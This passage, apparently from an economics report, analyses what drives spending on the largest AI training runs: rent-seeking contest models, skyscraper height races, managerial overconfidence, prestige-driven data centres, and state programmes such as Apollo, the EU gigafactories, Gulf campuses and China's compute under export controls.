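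These results assume one prize of fixed size, equally able firms, and spending that is lost if the firm fails, none of which fits AI very well. A losing developer can still sell or rent out its chips, so competing costs less than in the model. Spending also improves the technology, which can make the prize larger. Corchón also analyzes a version where the prize grows with the contestants' combined efforts. Firms then spend more, but some of the spending creates value.

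The formula also assumes that doubling a firm's spending doubles its weight in the contest. If a firm that spends x instead has weight x^ε, with ε at most 1, each firm spends ε times as much as the formula predicts. An ε of 0.5 would cut the $160 billion to $80 billion. Nobody has measured ε for AI. Diminishing returns to compute suggest that it is low, but it may be high if customers all switch to a slightly better model.

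When firms differ in ability, the weaker ones spend less or drop out. By Corchón's formula, if one of the five firms has to pay at least a third more than the others for the same effect, it should spend nothing. A company with worse algorithms has less reason to join the race, unless it values something besides expected profit.

If several firms divide a market in proportion to their spending, the result is the same as when one firm wins the whole market, because a firm that cares only about average returns treats a fifth of $1 trillion like a one-in-five chance of getting all of it. In *A partially exclusive rent-seeking contest*, Leppälä (2021) studies a different case, in which each firm seeks its own prize and wins it if its performance comes close enough to the best. The table applies the formula to five firms, each with a possible prize of $1 trillion.

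| Expected number of winners | Spending per firm | Total spending | Share of the prizes won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $160 billion | $800 billion | 80% |
| 2 | $240 billion | $1,200 billion | 60% |
| 2.5 | $250 billion | $1,250 billion | 50% |
| 4 | $160 billion | $800 billion | 20% |
| 5 | None | None | None |

Spending is highest when half the firms can expect to win. With fewer winners, each firm's chances are poor, and with more, a firm can win without much effort. The increase in spending depends on the second winner adding a second $1 trillion prize. If two winners received $500 billion each, every firm would spend $120 billion, which is less than in the original contest. More than one AI company has earned large revenue so far, but nobody knows how much of OpenAI's future income would otherwise go to Anthropic or Google.

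### Buildings meant to be the tallest

In these contests, firms want only money. Economists can use skyscrapers to study builders who may also want the title of tallest building, because heights are public and economists can estimate which height would have been most profitable.

Frank Woolworth, who ran a chain of discount stores, told his builder that the publicity from owning the world's tallest building would far outweigh any losses on it. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Skyscrapers* (Helsley and Strange, 2007) recounts this and the New York race that followed in the late 1920s. The Chrysler Building's first plan was for 809 feet. When the Manhattan Company announced 840 feet, Chrysler's architect raised his plan to 925, and the Manhattan Company finished at 927. But Chrysler's architect had secretly designed a spire, which brought his building to 1,048 feet. The Empire State Building's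 owners then planned 1,050 feet, decided that two feet was too small a lead, and spent over $750,000 on a mooring mast for airships that brought the height to 1,250. None of the three buildings proved a good investment, and more than forty floors of the Empire State Building stood empty during the Depression.

In Helsley and Strange's model, a builder receives the building's ordinary profit plus a fixed value v if the building is the tallest. A builder who moves first may build so high that a rival would have to give up more than v in profit to win. This could explain why some records last for decades. If the builders choose at the same time, they pick their heights at random so that rivals can't predict them, from the most profitable height up to the point where winning would cost more than v. On average they build too high and lose all or part of the prize's value on unprofitable floors.

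When the builders are identical, the average building gets closer to its profitable height as more of them compete, but the tallest gets only a little closer. Helsley and Strange's formula implies that the winner gives up, on average, two-thirds of the prize v when there are two builders, five-ninths when there are five, and never less than half. For five AI companies competing for a $1 trillion prize, the formula gives average spending of $200 billion per company but $556 billion for the largest spender. The $556 billion is about three and a half times the Tullock figure, because the biggest spender always wins in this model. If AI customers or investors reward only the leader, the largest project could be far bigger than the industry's average.

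The history in the paper shows that some builders wanted to be tallest, but it can't show how common this was or how many floors it added. Jason Barr, an economist at Rutgers University, tried to measure this in a 2008 draft, *Skyscraper Height*, using 458 Manhattan towers of at least 100 metres completed between 1895 and 2004. Barr related their heights to plot size, location, zoning, interest rates, construction costs and the demand for offices, and then added measures of status.

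One of these measures was the average height of earlier towers. New buildings were about 1.1 feet taller for every foot this average rose. It rose by 177 feet over the century, so Barr concluded that the wish to stand out was adding about 15 floors by the end of the century. But the estimate only just passes a weak test of statistical significance, and the rising average could reflect anything else that favoured taller buildings. Corporate headquarters were only about two floors taller than comparable buildings, and the data are consistent with no difference.

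Barr also estimated how far individual towers exceeded their most profitable height. The Empire State Building exceeded it by the most, with 102 floors against a predicted 48, and most of the other towers high on the list were former record holders or corporate headquarters. But the regression behind these predictions explains only 41% of the variation in height, so the 54 extra floors also reflect any factors it leaves out. In 1930, the economists Clark and Kingston calculated that 63 floors would be most profitable on a slightly smaller plot opposite Grand Central Station, and that 100 floors would still return about 7% a year at 1929 rents. The Empire State Building was probably too tall to maximize profit, but how much too tall is very uncertain.

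Barr's later papers differ on the role of status. *Skyscrapers and the Skyline* (Barr, 2010) tracked the number and average height of Manhattan's new skyscrapers over time and found that both fit profit maximisation, with no systematic sign that builders added height to stand out. *Skyscraper Height* (Barr, 2012), the published version of the 2008 draft, accounted for where buildings stood in relation to each other and did find competition over height, which was stronger during booms. *Skyscrapers and Skylines* (Barr, 2013) found that New York and Chicago each built higher when the other did.

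These results can all be true if rivalry affects a few buildings at certain times and is too rare to move the average. Barr (2019) accepts that most tall buildings are roughly as tall as profit would predict, and lists nine possible explanations for the taller ones, including developers' egos, cheap credit, politicians' careers, tourism and advertising for a growing city. Even Woolworth's motive was partly commercial, since the publicity helped sell goods. The largest training run is a record by definition, so record towers are a better guide to it than ordinary office blocks. But there are few record towers, and economists disagree most about what drove them.

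Record-breaking towers also have a reputation for signalling economic crises. In 1999, the economist Andrew Lawrence pointed out that several had opened around the start of one, and journalists came to call this the skyscraper curse. Barr, Mizrach and Mundra tested the idea in *Skyscraper Height and the Business Cycle* (2015), and Barr (2017) summarises the results. Ten of the record-breaking buildings since 1890 were announced while the US economy was growing, but the peak came anywhere from zero to 45 months later. Only half opened during a downturn. There were also at least 28 panics, crises or severe downturns in 125 years, so there is nearly always one close to a new record.

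The economists then found that the height of the tallest building completed each year in the United States, Canada, China and Hong Kong did not help to predict economic output. This is good evidence against treating a single tower as a warning of recession. It doesn't show that the record towers were worth building, because a project can lose money without a recession. Similarly, a record data centre is little help in predicting when AI investment might fall.

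### Spare cash and overconfidence

Managers can also spend too much without any rival. Jensen (1986), in *Agency Cost of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers*, explains why this is most likely in companies with free cash flow, the cash left after funding every project worth its cost. Shareholders would like this money back, but managers may prefer to keep it because a larger company gives them more power and often more pay. Jensen's main example was the oil industry, which had earned a great deal from high prices and kept spending heavily on exploration that returned too little. Debt reduces this waste because managers must use some of the cash to pay interest.

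Jensen's paper offers a theory and examples from the takeovers of its time, so it doesn't show how much money managers waste in general. Applied to AI, the theory implies that big technology companies were most at risk of overspending while they could pay for data centres from their profits. Now that the spending of the five largest exceeds their operating cash flow, lenders and new shareholders should act as more of a check. That check will be weak, though, if these outside investors are as excited as the managers.

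Other managers mean well but overrate their own projects. Malmendier and Tate (2005), in *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment*, looked for such managers among the chief executives of 477 large American companies between 1980 and 1994. Chief executives often receive options to buy their company's shares at a fixed price. Since their jobs already depend on the company, a cautious executive would cash in profitable options fairly early. Malmendier and Tate classified executives as overconfident if they repeatedly held such options for longer.

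Investment at these executives' companies tracked available cash more closely, especially at companies that would otherwise have had to sell shares. This fits overconfidence, because executives who think the market undervalues their company will spend its cash freely but be reluctant to issue shares. Executives might also hold options because they have inside knowledge, but on average these executives did not profit from waiting to exercise them. The study shows that personal beliefs affect investment, but not that any particular project was a mistake, and few of the companies resembled a young AI developer.

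Overconfidence can raise or lower spending in a contest. In *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (Santos-Pinto and Sekeris, 2025), each player believes that its own effort counts λ times as much as it really does. In the simplest case, each firm then spends

x = λ(n − 1)V / (n − 1 + λ)²

Suppose all five AI companies think their dollars are twice as effective as they are. Each now spends $222 billion, for a total of $1.11 trillion, which is more than the prize is worth. Each expects to gain $111 billion because it thinks it has a one-in-three chance of winning, but its actual chance is one in five, so it should expect to lose $22 billion.

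Spending in this example peaks when λ is 4. Beyond that, each firm is so sure of winning that it sees little point in spending more. With only two firms, any overconfidence reduces spending, for the same reason. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris also find that overconfidence always brings more firms into the contest, and that it can keep out firms that are more realistic. Mild overconfidence among several rivals therefore leads to more spending than extreme overconfidence in one or two, at least if the firms are overestimating their own ability. A founder who overestimates the prize would spend more.

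### Do founders with voting control spend more?

Founders can act on such beliefs most easily when nobody can fire them. Mark Zuckerberg has a majority of the votes at Meta, though he owns a much smaller share of the company, because his special shares carry ten votes each. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have a majority of the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent. No founder has such control at Amazon or Microsoft.

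Wachter and Wachter's figures give little support to the idea that founders' control makes a large difference to how fast companies increase AI spending. The combined capital expenditure of Meta and Alphabet, which are founder-controlled, grows 3.4-fold between 2024 and the forecast for 2026, compared with 3.0-fold for Amazon and Microsoft. Microsoft's alone grows fourfold, faster than either founder-controlled company's. Four companies are too few to settle the matter, especially as some of Amazon's spending goes to warehouses.

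Voting control also lets a founder make sound long-term investments that impatient shareholders would block, so high spending does not by itself show ambition. Stronger evidence would be a founder who kept spending after a project's results had disappointed and investors had turned against it. Meta went through something like this in 2022, when its shares lost almost two-thirds of their value while it was spending heavily on virtual reality. Shareholders could not remove Zuckerberg, but he still gave way to some extent. He kept the project but cut costs elsewhere, and Meta's capital expenditure fell by roughly a tenth the next year.

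### The largest cluster as a trophy

The contest between Colossus 2 in Memphis and Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana is the closest parallel to the New York skyscraper race. Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX and its AI business, has often advertised the size and speed of the Colossus projects. In July 2025, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Meta was on course to be the first AI lab with a cluster of more than one gigawatt, at another site called Prometheus, and that Hyperion could grow to five gigawatts. Epoch AI forecasts that by January 2028 Hyperion will have about two and a half times the computing power of Colossus 2 in late 2026.

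Profit could explain both the projects and the boasting. A single large site makes it easier to train one model across many chips, and publicity about it can attract researchers, customers and investors. A company may also announce a very large site to discourage rivals, as the first builder does in Helsley and Strange's model. That strategy works whether the prize is money or prestige.

The Empire State Building's mooring mast raised the building's rank by height but added nothing to its rental income. Signs of similar spending on a data centre would be idle chips, or a last-minute expansion that follows a rival's announcement when demand hasn't changed. Outsiders can count buildings and cooling units in satellite images, but they can't see how busy the chips are, so they can't yet check for idle chips.

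Prestige probably affects the size of data centres more than the size of training runs, because companies advertise gigawatts and chip counts but rarely publish the FLOP of a run. The public sees the resulting model and its test scores, not the size of the run. If a smaller run produces a better model, as GPT-5's did compared with GPT-4.5's, a company that wants to be admired has good reason to choose the smaller run.

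### The fear of spending too little

Executives often say they would rather build too much than too little. In July 2024, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that the risk of underinvesting was "dramatically greater" for his company than the risk of overinvesting. Zuckerberg said in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that he thought the risk of spending too little was higher.

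Buying more chips than a company is sure to need may be ordinary business sense. Suppose a company earns 60 cents on each extra dollar of chips if it needs them, and loses 30 cents if it has to rent them out at a discount. It should buy them whenever the chance of needing them is above one in three. Alphabet and Meta have other businesses that can use spare chips, which keeps that loss small.

Amodei was more afraid of buying too much compute, and Anthropic had no search engine or social network to fund its spending. The companies' finances could therefore explain the difference between these executives, even if Amodei is no less ambitious.

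A fall in the price of used or rented chips would help show whether companies order chips mainly for profit or for fear of falling behind. Spare chips would bring in less, and a company that ran short could rent more of them cheaply, so companies that care about profit should order less in advance. If companies keep ordering as much as before, with no new evidence of demand, they are probably more afraid of falling behind than of losing money. The unsold servers and lower rental rates reported in early December 2026 may soon provide such a test.

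### Restraint in 2026

SpaceX's decision to rent out chips is hard to explain by ambition alone. Anthropic now rents all of Colossus 1, which had nearly half as much computing power as SpaceX's AI business was using at the end of 2025. A founder who wanted above all to train the largest model would probably not rent that much to a competitor. The contest model can explain the deal, because a firm that gets less out of each chip than its rivals do should spend less on the race and may earn more by renting its chips out.

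The deal is weaker evidence about the wish to own the largest site. Owners of record-breaking skyscrapers also let most of their floors to tenants and still held the record. Colossus 2 continued to grow after the agreement, and SpaceX can end one of its contracts with Anthropic on 90 days' notice. Musk may have wanted the biggest data centre and still preferred Anthropic's rent to a larger Grok. In that case, his ambition increased the supply of chips, which then went to the company that would pay most for them. A company's pursuit of prestige can therefore contribute to larger training runs even when another company does the training.

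OpenAI showed restraint of another kind when it shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), quotes the company's safety chief as saying the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. A company loses attention and sales when it gives up a launch, but a profit-seeking company might still do so to protect its reputation. OpenAI went on to release GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

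The decision also came after OpenAI had trained the model, so it saved no training compute. Axios reported in November 2026 that both OpenAI and Anthropic had internal models far more powerful than their public ones. If companies withhold more of their best models, published records will fall further behind actual training runs, and slower releases could be mistaken for slower growth in compute.

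Companies would reduce the size of runs more directly if they agreed on restraint. Amodei asked the US government for a narrow exemption from competition law so that developers could discuss safety, while Sam Altman said safety work did not have to wait for one. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

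The contest model predicts that companies that care only about money would call for a joint slowdown, because each of the five firms in the example would gain from a joint cut but lose by cutting alone. Executives who sincerely fear the technology would ask for the same thing, so it's impossible to tell from such calls which motive is stronger. A company that reduced its own chip orders before its rivals had agreed to anything would provide much better evidence. Anthropic has not done so, and its stated compute commitments were still rising in November 2026, two months after the lawsuit.

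## What states spend, and why

A government can pay for a training run that no company would fund, because it doesn't have to earn the money back from customers. It may also want things that customers don't pay for, such as military advantage or international prestige. As far as is publicly known, no state has trained the largest model of its time.

Falcon 180B, which a research institute of the Abu Dhabi government released in September 2023, came closer than most state-backed models to the largest training runs. It had 180 billion parameters and trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, which took about 3.8e24 FLOP, a little under a fifth of GPT-4's total. The institute rented the chips from Amazon. Apertus, which Swiss public universities released in 2025, took about 6.3e24 FLOP on a public supercomputer, just over 1% of Grok 4's total. A secret government run could have been larger, but matching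 Grok 4 in three months would take about 160,000 H100s, which would be hard to buy unnoticed.

Governments and universities used to own most of the hardware. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) puts their share of total performance at about 60% in 2019 and 15% in 2025, while companies went from under 40% to about 80%. The remainder had mixed ownership or got more than a quarter of its funding from a government. The real shift may be bigger, since companies publish less about their machines. The falling share means only that companies' purchases grew much faster, not that governments bought less. Governments can also rent from cloud companies.

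### The Manhattan Project, Apollo and the AI boom

People who want a government to build advanced AI often cite the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and the Apollo program, which put Americans on the Moon. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009) puts their total costs at $22 billion and $98 billion in 2008 dollars. Prices have risen by roughly half since 2008, so the two together cost about $180 billion in today's money. The five largest hyperscalers expect to spend four times that in 2026.

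Shares of GDP allow for the smaller economy of the time:

| Spending | Period | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Peak year | 0.4% |
| Apollo program | Peak year | 0.4% |
| All of NASA | Peak of Apollo | 0.6% or 0.8% |
| US investment attributed to AI | First quarter of 2026 | 0.8% |
| All US computing infrastructure | First quarter of 2026 | 1.4–1.5% |
| Five hyperscalers, worldwide | First quarter of 2026 | 2% |

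The 0.8% for AI comes from Juniewicz (2026), *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*, and covers data centre construction, computing hardware and networking. Epoch AI counts computer spending above the 2015 to 2022 trend as AI investment, so the figure could include some ordinary office equipment. The 2% comes from Klein (2026), *The Growth Impulse from the Data Center Boom*, and is higher mainly because it includes foreign sites and spending unrelated to AI.

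The two figures for NASA probably reflect different measures of its budget. The Congressional Research Service puts the agency's 1966 funding at $4.5 billion, of which $3.0 billion went to Apollo. If $3.0 billion was 0.4% of GDP, then $4.5 billion was 0.6%.

Private AI investment has therefore reached at least the share of the economy that the US government spent on space at its peak, and twice the Manhattan Project's peak share. Some forecasts treat about 1% of GDP as a ceiling for AI spending. But these figures cover the whole industry, while renting the compute for a single model, Grok 4, would cost about $700 million, or 0.002% of GDP. Any large government could afford the largest run on record, so the main reason none has bought one is that governments haven't wanted to.

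The Congressional Research Service suggests that the US government pursued the atomic bomb and the Moon landing because both programmes answered a foreign threat, had one clear goal, and made something for the government's own use. The Service contrasts them with federal energy research after the oil crises of the 1970s, which cost more in total, though annual spending never exceeded 0.1% of GDP. Energy research had several conflicting goals, and its results had to sell on the open market. The government's Synthetic Fuels Corporation, set up to support projects too risky for industry, closed in 1986 after oil prices fell.

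AI has features of both. American politicians see a threat from China, but "advanced AI" is a much vaguer goal than a Moon landing, and most of the customers are private. Private investors are also already funding AI, which they did not do for the atomic bomb.

### How large a national project could be

Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, estimated that the US government could complete a training run of about 2e29 FLOP by the end of 2027. Epoch AI had earlier thought a run of that size feasible by 2030. It is about seven times as large as the largest run would be by the end of 2027 if training compute grew fivefold a year from Grok 4. Berg and Ho assumed political support and tested only whether there would be enough money, chips and power.

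For money, they took NASA's 0.8% of GDP, or $244 billion a year for three years. They set aside a fifth for costs other than hardware, assumed that a dollar buys 1.3 times as much computing power each year, and ran all the chips for 100 days:

$244 billion × 0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × 2.2e10 FLOP per second per dollar × 0.4 × 2 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 1.2e29 FLOP

The 0.4 is utilisation, and the 2 is the gain from 8-bit arithmetic.

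Berg and Ho also extrapolated Nvidia's sales to US customers and got a total of about 27 million H100-equivalents, which they say would perform about 3e29 FLOP in 100 days. With the same utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic as in the first calculation, the result is 1.8e29 FLOP, which is closer to their headline figure.

The estimates of money and chips look accurate or, if anything, low. Private investors were already spending at the assumed rate in early 2026. About 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The world had 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and that total was growing by a factor of 2.6 a year. At that share and growth rate, the United States probably passed 27 million around August 2026, more than a year earlier than estimated.

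The power estimate looks too optimistic. Berg and Ho calculated that 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average use. That is 274 watts per H100-equivalent, a quarter of the figure for OpenAI's data centres at the end of 2025. Newer chips are more efficient, but a fourfold improvement is a lot to expect in two years. Their power assumptions also include the 40% utilisation. If they multiplied the power by it, they made a mistake, because a chip working at 40% of its peak speed uses far more than 40% of its peak power. Without that factor, the project would need 18.5 gigawatts, over twice the 8.8 gigawatts of new gas plants they expected to be available.

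Berg and Ho chose a single site as the hardest case for power, and no planned site comes close to the size they assumed. Colossus 2 has less than 6% of the 27 million, and Hyperion would have 14% in January 2028. A national run would have to connect many sites, and the government would have to take chips away from companies that use them to serve customers. The government could use the Defense Production Act to put its orders ahead of other buyers', but Berg and Ho did not account for how much its demand would raise prices. They also warn that a jump of this size would need many trial runs first, and that a war over Taiwan might both prompt the project and cut off its chip supply.

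*IV. The Project*, an essay in the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, predicted that Washington would begin to consider such a project seriously around 2026 or 2027. By December 2026, the US government had not put the leading companies' chips under one programme.

### Prestige as a reason to spend

A state may also pay for something because it is expensive. In *The Price of Prestige* (2018), the political scientist Lilach Gilady argues that states buy certain weapons, space programmes and even foreign aid for this reason. She draws on the economist Thorstein Veblen's idea of conspicuous consumption, in which people buy some luxury goods to show that they can afford them, so a cheaper substitute wouldn't serve that purpose. One of her cases is the F-20, a cheap American fighter plane that no foreign government bought. Prestige could explain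 this, but so could ordinary caution, since the US Air Force hadn't bought the plane either and foreign governments could by then get the better-established F-16.

Daniel Nexon and Paul Musgrave, also political scientists, argue in a 2018 article that a dominant state needs others to accept its position, and will spend heavily on symbols of superiority when a rival puts that acceptance in doubt. They use this to explain why leading states pay for costly projects that they don't expect to bring much military or economic benefit. They examine the Chinese treasure fleets of the early fifteenth century and the Apollo program.

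The evidence that Apollo was funded for prestige is strong. In May 1961, the heads of NASA and the Defense Department recommended space projects to President Kennedy explicitly to raise national prestige. The next year, Kennedy told NASA's head, "I'm not that interested in space", and insisted on beating the Soviet Union to the Moon. Military concerns help to explain why Congress was alarmed, since rockets and missiles share technology and Soviet successes in space suggested a lead in missiles too. They do not explain why the money went to a Moon landing, because the Saturn V rocket was far too large to be a useful weapon and the armed forces had their own missile programmes. Apollo also brought contracts and jobs to many states, which probably helped it survive in Congress.

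Musgrave and Nexon picked cases where practical benefits seemed small, so their cases can't show how often prestige drives state spending. Prestige does little to explain the Manhattan Project, because most of Congress didn't know what the money was for and a secret weapon can't impress anyone until its owner reveals it. Fear that Germany would get the bomb first is enough to explain why the project began.

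In AI, prestige and security can lead a state to buy the same thing. Gilady's argument implies that a state seeking status will want a large data centre at home even if renting one abroad is cheaper. But a state that fears losing access to foreign data centres will want the same. The evidence for a prestige motive would be stronger if a government insisted on having the largest site and then cared little who used it.

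### Concorde and the cost of withdrawing

Concorde, the supersonic airliner that Britain and France built together, shows how a state project can continue after its commercial case has failed. The two governments signed a treaty in November 1962 with no provision for either to withdraw. When a new British government tried to leave two years later, its lawyers advised that France could sue for damages in the International Court of Justice, and Britain stayed in. By the late 1960s, airlines held options on more than 70 aircraft. Pan Am and TWA gave up theirs in January 1973. In the end, only the two countries' national airlines flew Concorde, with 14 aircraft between them.

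Besides prestige, Britain and France wanted Concorde to protect aerospace jobs and help them keep up with American manufacturers. Britain also hoped that cooperation would help it join the European Economic Community. The United States had similar ambitions for its own supersonic airliner, but Congress stopped funding it in 1971. The American project had no treaty partner, which suggests that the treaty mattered as well as the prestige. The comparison is limited, though, because Boeing was already selling large airliners and America had less to lose by stopping.

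### What governments are buying now

Present programmes differ greatly in how much of the announced capacity exists and in who would use it.

| Programme | Announced | Built by late 2026 | Intended users |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU gigafactories | Up to seven, with at least 600,000 accelerators in all | None | Companies, researchers and public bodies |
| UAE–US campus | 5 gigawatts | Buildings for 0.2 gigawatts | Mainly international AI and cloud companies |
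| Humain, Saudi Arabia | Over 6 gigawatts | A small part | Saudi and international customers |
| Huawei Horinger, China | 0.35 gigawatts by early 2028 | 0.17 gigawatts | Huawei and its cloud customers |

The European Union's plan is the most explicitly public. Stan's *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the EU invited companies to bid to build up to seven "gigafactories", large AI data centres that would together more than double the bloc's AI compute. The headline cost is €30 billion, of which private investors are to provide €20 billion. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) gives minimum sizes of 75,000 AI chips at each of four sites and 100,000 at each of the other three. If the chips were all Nvidia GB200s, the seven sites together would have about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, the same as Colossus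 2 alone. Later chips would raise that figure, but American sites will have them too.

Very little of the public money is certain. The EU has committed €1 billion, which member states must at least match. Another €4 billion depends on a budget for the years after 2027 that governments have not yet agreed on. Each larger site can receive up to €200 million from the EU at first and €800 million later, and each smaller site can receive up to half those amounts, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026).

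The money also buys computing time rather than paying for construction. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that public bodies promise to buy this time once a site is running, and that the EU's promise can't exceed 17% of the cost of the site's computing equipment. Private partners have to raise the money up front and find other customers. Those customers may include the American hyperscalers that the plan is supposed to make Europe less dependent on, and the chips will probably be American too.

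Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported in October that Brussels had received no bids for AI gigafactories and had moved the deadline from 12 November to 3 December. Bidders often wait until the last day, so the absence of bids doesn't prove a lack of interest. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) then moved the deadline for the four smaller sites to February 2027, to give member states time to approve their budgets. This is roughly the reverse of Concorde, where governments committed early and could not get out.

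EuroHPC JU expects the sites to open within 18 months of selection (*The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call*, 2026), so in the second half of 2028 at the latest if it selects them in early 2027. A finished large site could hold a cluster like the one behind GPT-6. But it would also have to serve startups, researchers and public authorities, and it can't give all its chips to one model for three months while sharing them among hundreds of users. The stated motive is sovereignty, meaning control over technology that Europe now mostly imports. Support for European industry explains the design at least as well as prestige does.

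In the Gulf, the ambitions are larger and the users are mostly foreign. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) announced a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, starting with one gigawatt under the Emirati company G42. According to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*, builders have finished the two buildings for the first 200 megawatts, or 4% of the planned five gigawatts, and are preparing them for operation. At the power OpenAI's fleet uses per H100-equivalent, 200 megawatts would support about 180,000 H100-equivalents. A developer using all of them could repeat Grok 4's training run in three months.

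The rest may not go to one place. Stan (2026) reports in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* that, after Iran named the campus as a target, the UAE decided to replace it with a network of smaller, hardened sites. Such a network is better suited to serving users than to one large training run.

Saudi Arabia's state-backed Humain plans more than six gigawatts of data centres and was seeking a first $2.5 billion from investors in September 2026, according to the business newspaper الاقتصادية's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). At $38 billion per gigawatt, the $2.5 billion would cover about 1% of the cost. Both countries have land and energy to offer and want income that doesn't depend on oil and gas. That gives them a good commercial reason to build data centres, but they could earn this income without training the largest model themselves.

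Gulf funds could affect training runs more directly as investors. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reports that regional funds were discussing joining a $20 billion to $30 billion OpenAI funding round. The whole round would cover about half to two-thirds of the cash OpenAI expected to use up in 2026, though other investors would presumably provide part of it.

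### China and the effect of export controls

China's government has promoted regional computing centres for years. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports an official national capacity equal to about 800,000 H100s in June 2025. Epoch AI estimates that China has received about 10% of AI compute since 2022, which would give it closer to two million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The chips are spread over many sites and owners.

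The best-documented large site is Huawei's in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that it has 81,000 H100-equivalents and cost $6.4 billion. In three months, the whole site could perform about 2.5e26 FLOP, half of Grok 4's training compute. Horinger has about 5% of Colossus 2's capacity of 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and a building due to open in December 2026 would bring it to the 7% that Epoch AI reports. Horinger uses 2,100 watts per H100-equivalent, about twice as much as OpenAI's fleet, because Huawei's chips are less efficient.

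Kyle Chan, in written testimony to a US House committee, said China is short of both money and chips. Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion over three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together.

Still, US export controls would soon limit what extra money could buy. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* explains that controls on chipmaking equipment make it expensive for China to produce chips at the scale large runs need, and that Chinese developers prefer Western chips partly because the software is more reliable. Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Even if it smuggled in ten times as much high-bandwidth memory as its domestic supply in 2028, Epoch AI expects it to reach only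 about 11%. Smuggled AI chips already make up perhaps a third of China's compute, though that estimate is very uncertain.

American export policy could change this faster than Chinese subsidies could. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that if Washington allowed three million of Nvidia's H200 chips into China in a year, they would add more computing power than China could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100, so the shipment would equal 37 Horingers. Chinese companies would still have to find the money to buy the chips.

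### What states have changed so far

State spending has had almost no direct effect on the size of the largest run. Companies trained all the known record holders, from GPT-3 to Grok 4, and own every data centre that Epoch AI lists as having held the size record since August 2024. If every government had doubled its AI budget in 2025, that year's largest run would probably have been the same size.

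US government purchases are too small to change this. In July 2025, the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. At their maximum, the four contracts total 6% of OpenAI's revenue that year. Gulf money matters more, but Anthropic's record share sale suggests that other investors would have replaced much of it in 2026. If those investors lose confidence, Gulf money could become harder to replace, since a state fund may keep investing for strategic reasons. Epoch AI warned that the war with Iran could disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

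Permits may matter more in future. In July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up approval of large data centres and offer federal land for them. Construction of Colossus 2 and OpenAI's Texas site had already begun, so the order can't explain those projects. It could affect training runs from about 2027, when sites approved under it start to open. American subsidies for new chip factories take even longer to have an effect. Taiwan's early subsidy of TSMC had a much larger effect. The government provided nearly half of the company's starting capital in 1987, long before large AI models existed.

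Export controls have clearly reduced the size of the largest Chinese runs. Their effect on the world's largest run is harder to judge. They leave more chips for American buyers, which might have made that run larger in 2026, when chips were scarce. But they also weaken foreign competitors, and American developers may spend less when they face less competition.

The fastest way for a government to increase the size of the largest training run would be to pool chips that companies already own. Berg and Ho estimate that consolidation alone could multiply the compute behind the largest project by four or five. At the end of 2025, the five largest developers together had about 3.5 times as much computing power as OpenAI alone, which is similar to their estimate. A government could pool these chips without first building any data centres, but it would need the legal power and the political will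 to interrupt services that more than a billion people use.

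## Cost overruns, delays and investment busts in earlier large projects

A treaty kept Concorde going, but large projects without one also tend to finish late and cost more than planned. If AI data centres do the same, the largest training runs will be smaller than their backers expect. A site that opens late postpones the runs that need it, and one that goes over budget leaves less money for chips.

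Most of the evidence on large projects comes from Bent Flyvbjerg, an economic geographer at the University of Oxford and the IT University of Copenhagen. According to strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?*, his database covers more than 16,000 projects from over 20 fields and 136 countries, going back to 1910. Flyvbjerg and the journalist Dan Gardner report in their 2023 book *How Big Things Get Done* that 8.5% of these projects met both their budget and their schedule, and only 0.5% also delivered the promised benefits (quoted in Friedemann, *Why large projects fail. Especially Renewable Energy*).

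### How often projects meet their targets

Flyvbjerg measures cost overrun by dividing a project's actual cost by its estimated cost, after removing inflation. He takes the estimate from the final investment decision, when the owner commits to building. Earlier estimates are usually lower, so overruns measured this way look smaller than those in most news reports.

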